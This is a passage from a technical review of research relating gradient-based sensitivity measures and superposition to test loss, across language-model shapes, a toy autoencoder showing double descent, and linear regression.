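G is not an exact measure of vulnerability either, because it averages over examples, while attackers usually tailor the change to each input. If the attacker must make the same change to every input, the average squared movement of the outputs is at most ε² times the largest eigenvalue of G. Tailored changes can move the outputs further. In the earlier network whose Jacobian is (1, 0) on half of its inputs and (0, 1) on the rest, the average squared movement is at most 0.5ε² for a shared change but can reach ε² for tailored changes. To a first approximation, the average squared movement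 from the strongest tailored changes lies between ε² times the largest eigenvalue of G and ε² times its trace. The norm F, multiplied by ε², is also in this range, but it can be higher or lower than the actual movement.

The results support the weight account most strongly when the features are known and the encoder and decoder nearly match. In these networks, individual overlaps predict the direction of attacks, and removing the overlap removes the attacks. The support is weaker in deep networks, where overlap in one layer can predict side effects without predicting whether the attack succeeds.

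The rise in effective features under adversarial training is the most informative result for the gradient account. Adversarial training trains a network to respond less to small harmful changes, so it should usually reduce the sensitivity that G measures. If the effective number of features can rise at the same time, low sensitivity does not imply little superposition. This fits Sun and colleagues' later description of F as a measure of response rather than a count of features. However, none of the adversarial studies computed G or F. Computing them for ordinary and robust versions of the same classifier would show whether sensitivity and the number of features move in opposite directions.

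## What experiments on trained networks of different shapes found

Sun and colleagues tested the gradient account most directly. They trained networks of many shapes and checked whether a gradient measure follows the test loss, which is the error on data not used in training. A network's shape is its depth (the number of layers) and its width (the number of dimensions in each layer). If the number of parameters is fixed, a deeper network has to be narrower.

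The May and October versions of the paper both report a strong association with test loss, but they use different measures. Better networks had more overlap relative to their total response in the May version and a smaller response in the October version.

### From more overlap to less response

In May, *Law of Neural Interaction* reported that networks with a higher off-diagonal ratio had a lower test loss. The correlation was −0.896 in a convolutional network, −0.856 in a vision transformer and −0.718 in a GRU, which reads its input one step at a time. Among language models with 0.3 to 10 million parameters, the correlation was −0.967 across the best shapes. The paper attributed this to benign superposition, the reuse of structure across inputs. A comparison with scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, gave much weaker support.

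These correlations describe different quantities. The definition was about overlap between inputs, and one experiment did compare input pixels. But in the vision transformer, the matrix came from the last normalization layer. A standard vision transformer has little after that layer except a linear classifier, so this matrix is close to the Gram matrix of the classifier's weights. For the language models, the paper used the 64 × 64 matrix of random combinations of logits, which compares outputs.

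The language-model ratio has a simpler interpretation than benign superposition. Because the 64 combinations are random, the diagonal of the matrix should be fairly even, so by the earlier formula the ratio is roughly 1 − r/64, where r is the matrix's effective rank. A high ratio therefore mostly means that the outputs respond along few directions. Repeated amplification in a deeper network can cause this by itself, and the best shapes tend to be deeper in larger models.

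The October version replaced the ratio with the norm F of the full input matrix and extended the experiments to larger models.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Off-diagonal ratio | Norm F |
| Matrix for language models | 64 × 64, compares outputs | 65,536 × 65,536, compares inputs |
| Largest language model | 10 million parameters | 50 million parameters |
| Correlation with test loss across the best shapes | −0.967 | 0.973 |
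| Explanation of good performance | Structure shared across inputs | Less amplification of errors |

Both results can be true because F = τ/√r. If a network becomes much less sensitive overall, F can fall even if the remaining sensitivity is concentrated in fewer directions, which raises the ratio. But the first explanation is that good networks exploit overlap, while the second is that a large response is a sign that the network magnifies its own mistakes.

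### Language models with the same number of parameters

For the October version, Sun and colleagues trained byte-level language models on web text at twelve parameter budgets. Within each budget, they varied the depth and adjusted the other dimensions to keep the parameter count within 0.5% of the target. They trained 254 models covering 152 shapes and averaged repeated runs of the same shape.

At 30 million parameters, for example, the shapes ranged from one layer of width 1,600 to 64 layers of width 204. The one-layer model had a test loss of 1.295 nats per byte and an F of about 7,300. The shape with the best validation loss had 32 layers of width 268, a test loss of 1.031 and an F of about 70. (Validation data are a separate set used to choose between models.)

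The table shows the correlation between F and test loss at every budget.

| Parameters (millions) | Shapes | Correlation of F with test loss | Depth with best validation loss | Depth with lowest F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.71 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 0.27 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | −0.19 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 12 | −0.06 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 12 | 0.18 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.55 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.61 | 8 | 24 |
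| 10 | 12 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.95 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.95 | 24 | 12 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.96 | 32 | 20 |
| 50 | 17 | 0.97 | 40 | 48 |

The correlation is at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards. Differences in parameter count cannot explain this, because the count hardly varies within a budget. Sun and colleagues treat this as the main evidence that good shapes amplify errors less. They describe the weak and negative correlations as the lower boundary of the effect.

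At a small budget of one million parameters, the one-layer model has an F of about 1,000, roughly a seventh of the best model's. But its test loss is 1.703, higher than the 1.589 of the best model, which has five layers. A model can be insensitive because it has learned little, so low sensitivity alone does not show that a model is good.

At large budgets, the correlation depends heavily on the shallow models, which are much more sensitive and much less accurate than the rest. The 20-million and 30-million budgets each include eight shapes with 12 or more layers. Among these, the correlation calculated from the published values is −0.13 at 20 million and −0.36 at 30 million. It remains positive at the other three large budgets, but two of those have only four or five such shapes. The deep shapes differ in test loss by less than 1%, so there is little variation in loss to correlate with F.

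F is also too noisy to rank similar shapes. It depends on the number of examples and varies between training runs. One run of a 12-layer model with 15 million parameters had an F of 141, and the published two-run average implies that the other had an F of about 209. That gap is larger than most differences between the deeper shapes at this budget.

F can rule out bad shapes at large parameter budgets but is a poor guide to the best one. At 20 million parameters, the shape with the lowest F has 12 layers and a test loss of 1.084, compared with 1.076 for the shape with the best validation loss and 1.317 for the one-layer model. At one million parameters, the one-layer model has the lowest F but is among the worst.

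### Comparing models of different sizes

Sun and colleagues also compared the best-shaped models from each of the twelve budgets. F falls from about 15,000 in the smallest model to 23 in the largest, and test loss also falls from each model to the next. The correlation between F and test loss is 0.973, and the rank correlation is 1.

This comparison provides weaker evidence about shape than the comparisons within a budget. Larger models have more parameters and also trained on more text, so any quantity that improves steadily with scale would produce the same ranking. Parameter count alone predicts the validation loss of the twelve models better than F does, with an R² of 0.988 against 0.937.

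The experiments do provide some evidence about the best shape. A curve fitted to all 152 shapes puts the best depth at about

5.3 × (P / 1 million)^0.46

for a model with P parameters. The parameter count of a transformer is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so the best width grows approximately as P^0.27. Going from 1 million to 50 million parameters multiplies the best depth by 6 and the best width by 2.9.

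The weight account suggests a different pattern. Suppose that overlap adds a term A/w to the loss, where w is the width, as in Liu and colleagues' inverse-width law, and that limited depth d adds a similar term B/d. With dw² fixed, w is proportional to √(P/d), and the size-dependent loss becomes

A′ √(d/P) + B/d,

where A′ is another constant. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d^(3/2) proportional to √P, so the best depth grows as P^(1/3). The best width grows at the same rate. Both would then rise 3.7-fold between 1 million and 50 million parameters.

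The measured exponents, 0.46 and 0.27, do not match this prediction, but Sun and colleagues do not think the difference refutes it. The size of the MLPs and the amount of training data also changed between models. The models in each budget had the same number of parameters but used different amounts of compute. The researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each depth, and doing so could change which depth is best. The experiment also did not measure overlap in any layer, so it cannot separate a loss caused by overlap from other disadvantages of being narrow.

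### A shared peak in a toy autoencoder

To explain why F and test loss might move together, Sun and colleagues returned to the tied autoencoder and varied the amount of training data instead of the shape. They used double descent, in which test loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the dataset or the model grows.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) ran the original experiment in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They trained an autoencoder with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was absent from 99.9% of inputs, and they rescaled every input to length 1. With few training examples, the network memorized them by arranging their hidden vectors as the corners of a regular polygon, so the examples were in superposition. With many examples, it represented five features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Test loss peaked between the two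 regimes, where the network formed neither a clean polygon of examples nor a pentagon of features.

Henighan and colleagues published their results alongside a replication by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, who found that general features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training data. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the double descent peak with 1,000 features, each absent from 99% of inputs. He also found double descent in a network with separate encoder and decoder weights and a hidden ReLU, and in a toy version of a language model's unembedding, so the effect is not specific to tied weights.

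Sun and colleagues used the same number of features and sparsity as Hobbhahn, with two hidden dimensions and 22 training sets of 3 to 40,000 examples. At this sparsity, Jermyn's rule predicts the change to general features at about 1,000 examples. The table compares the trained network with a constant predictor, which ignores its input and always returns the average training example.

| Training examples | Test loss of the network | Test loss of the constant predictor | F of the network |
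|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1026 | 1.3185 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 1.0036 | 1.0561 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.0321 | 1.0023 | 42 |
| 200 | 1.2483 | 0.9971 | 380 |
| 500 | 1.5340 | 0.9947 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 1.0583 | 0.9936 | 55 |
| 1,946 | 0.9945 | 0.9932 | 2.9 |
| 40,000 | 0.9932 | 0.9924 | 2.2 |

Loss and F both peak at 500 examples, and their correlation over all 22 training set sizes is 0.979. Without the 200- and 500-example networks, the correlation calculated from the published averages falls to 0.48. Most of that drop comes from the smallest training set, where loss is high and F is low, and removing that point as well brings the correlation back to 0.92. Loss and F are associated around the peak, but the association does not extend to networks that memorize a few examples.

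Sun and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this exception. A flexible enough function can fit each training example with a narrow spike and stay flat everywhere else. Such a function would memorize the data perfectly, but its average sensitivity on test inputs could be arbitrarily small because almost none of them fall on a spike.

The peak's height, which strongly affects the correlation, also varies between experiments. In Jermyn's replication the test loss rose as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference, although both found the same three regimes.

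A more serious problem is that the constant predictor beats the trained network at every size from 100 examples upwards. Even at 40,000 examples, its loss is 0.9924 and the trained network's is 0.9932. A network that always returned zero would have a loss of about 1. The constant predictor has an F of zero, because its output never changes. As F falls after its peak, the trained network's performance returns to roughly that of a network that ignores its input. The fall in F therefore does not show that the network has learned to share dimensions well.

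Better training might change this result. Henighan and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps on the full dataset and thought the long training mattered, whereas Sun and colleagues used 3,000 steps and batches of at most 2,048 examples. But the possible gain is small. Five of 1,000 equally common features account for about 0.5% of the average squared length of the inputs, so recovering those five perfectly would lower the loss by at most about 0.005.

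### Why the peak is mostly a change in size

Because F = τ/√r and the effective ranks r of these networks average between about 1.2 and 2, differences in effective rank can change F by a factor of only about 1.3. F varies by a factor of more than 2,000, so nearly all of the variation comes from total sensitivity τ.

In this experiment, gradients add little information beyond what the size of the weights already provides. Because G = H E[D_x] H in the toy network, doubling every entry of W multiplies F by 16, provided the same outputs stay on. Weights about four times as large would therefore be enough to raise F from 2.2 at 40,000 examples to 670 at the peak. Henighan and colleagues had already found that the norm of W is larger before the network learns general features and then drops sharply.

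The straight-line relation between F and test loss is also partly the result of cancellation. Sun and colleagues fit it as

test loss ≈ 1.0017 + 0.00076 F.

The straight line describes these 22 networks but does not explain them, although it looks as if each unit of F adds a fixed amount of error. The loss splits exactly into the average squared length of the inputs, a term from the network's response to them, terms involving the biases, and a term for how well the outputs match the inputs. At the peak, the response adds about 5.7 to the loss and the bias terms subtract about 5.1, so the peak is what remains after these large terms nearly cancel. The line is not an explanation because the sizes of these terms relative to F change with the amount of data.

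### An exact relation in linear regression

Sun and colleagues then turned to a simpler model in which they could prove why error and F rise together. Suppose the correct output is the inner product of p inputs with a vector b*, and a linear predictor uses a fitted vector b instead:

f(x) = b^T x.

The derivative of the output with respect to the inputs is b at every point. Therefore G = b b^T, and its norm is F = |b|². If the test inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

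R = E[((b − b*)^T x)²] = |b − b*|².

Expanding the square and writing S for |b*|² gives

R = F + S − 2 b^T b*.

The last term measures how well the predictor matches the true signal. Suppose b* = (1, 0), so that only the first input matters. A predictor with b = (0, 0) has F = 0 and R = 1. Learning the signal changes b to (1, 0), which raises F to 1 and lowers R to 0. If the predictor then fits noise and b becomes (1, 3), F rises to 10 and R to 9. So F can rise either because the predictor learned the signal or because it fit noise.

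Noise can produce large coefficients when the training data barely constrain some direction. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, one example per row. The fit divides the noise along each singular direction of X by the corresponding singular value, which measures how much the inputs spread in that direction. If the singular value is 0.1 and the noise component is 0.3, the coefficient's error is 0.3/0.1 = 3. This error adds its square, 9, to R. It also adds 9 to F on average over the noise, because the cross terms with the signal cancel.

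Very small singular values are most common when the number of examples n is close to the number of inputs p, where linear regression shows its double-descent peak. Sun and colleagues simulated this with 128 inputs and S = 1, choosing the shortest vector b when several fit equally well. The table gives medians over 128 repetitions.

| Training examples | R, no noise | F, no noise | R, noise of 0.3 | F, noise of 0.3 |
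|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 96 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| 160 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| 512 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

Without noise there is no peak, and the error R equals 1 − F until the predictor is perfect, so a larger F always means a smaller error. With noise, R and F both peak at 128 examples, but between 32 and 96 examples the error falls as F rises because learning still outweighs the extra noise. *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts) similarly identifies three factors behind the peak in linear regression and shows that removing any one of them eliminates it.

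The identity explains how error and F can rise together, but not why they do so in the other experiments. The toy autoencoder's targets contain no noise, and its training loss at the peak is 0.96, far from an exact fit. Henighan and colleagues suggest that compression acts as noise, since two hidden dimensions cannot store all the features, so some error is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues do not identify the source of noise in the toy network and treat the regression as a model of one possible mechanism.

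These findings are even harder to extend to language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because standard training methods suppress it. Errors could still be amplified without producing a peak. To support that idea, Sun and colleagues prove that adding more of a fixed error to a model's ideal logits raises both the prediction loss and the unscaled norm, if the gradients of the error and of the ideal logits do not interact on average. They have not shown that real models meet this condition, and the result does not automatically carry over to F, which they compute from rescaled logits.

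The regression supports one of the earlier proposals for improving G, which is to subtract the response that the task requires. The error of the predictor is b − b*, and the gradient matrix of this error, (b − b*)(b − b*)^T, has a norm of exactly R. This is the target-corrected matrix E[(J − J*)^T (J − J*)] for a single output. With this correction, the gradient measure equals the error whether or not there is noise. F includes the required response, so it tracks the error only when that response stays roughly constant or the noise is much larger.

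### Sensitivity or superposition

The linear predictor has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions, so it cannot have superposition in the sense used in the toy models. Yet it shows the strong link between F and error that Sun and colleagues use to interpret their other results. A network only has to respond too strongly in the wrong directions for this link to appear.

Researchers linked sensitivity to generalization, or performance on new data, before anyone described sensitivity as superposition. Novak and colleagues, in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), found that the norm of the input–output Jacobian can predict how well image classifiers generalize, even for individual test points. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) measured how much random changes to the input change the output. In fully connected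 and convolutional networks, this sensitivity predicted test loss even when measured before training, and the study proposed using it to choose between architectures with little computation. It also found that dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques, lower sensitivity in the same way they lower test loss.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge this line of research and add the norm F of the averaged matrix. If shared directions matter to performance, F should predict test loss better than the trace τ, which measures only total sensitivity.

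F and the trace perform almost equally well in the available comparison, which covers one trained model of each of the seven shapes with 15 million parameters. The correlation with test loss is 0.906 for F and 0.896 for the trace, or 0.931 and 0.923 if the logits are left unscaled. The trace is slightly better at predicting how much a small random change to the input raises the prediction loss, with a correlation of 0.997 against 0.993 for F. Sun and colleagues therefore do not present F as a uniquely good diagnostic.

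The same seven models show what changes when F falls. The table compares the shallowest with three deeper ones.

| Layers | Trace τ | Effective rank | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,253 | 35 | 1,403 |
| 12 | 1,148 | 66 | 141 |
| 32 | 527 | 17 | 127 |
| 48 | 566 | 12 | 163 |

From 4 to 32 layers, total sensitivity falls by a factor of 16. The effective rank halves over the same range, so the remaining sensitivity lies along fewer directions. This concentration alone would raise F by about 40%, but the fall in total sensitivity outweighs it, and the 32-layer model has a lower F than the 4-layer model. The 12-layer model has the most widely spread sensitivity of the seven, but its test loss is close to those of the other deep models.

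At budgets of 10 million parameters or more, very shallow language models respond much more strongly to changes in their input, and predict text less well, than deeper ones. Superposition might be part of the reason, since overlapping features could amplify errors, but the experiments did not identify features or measure their overlap. The results are therefore evidence about sensitivity.

Comparing shapes with similar traces but different effective ranks would show whether shared directions matter beyond total sensitivity. Sun and colleagues list the trace for only seven of their 152 shapes, which is too few for this comparison because F can differ by almost half between two runs of the same shape. Even a clear result would be about directions in the space of input bytes. To connect it to superposition, researchers would also need to estimate the models' features and test whether the shapes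 with lower loss have less harmful overlap between features that occur together.
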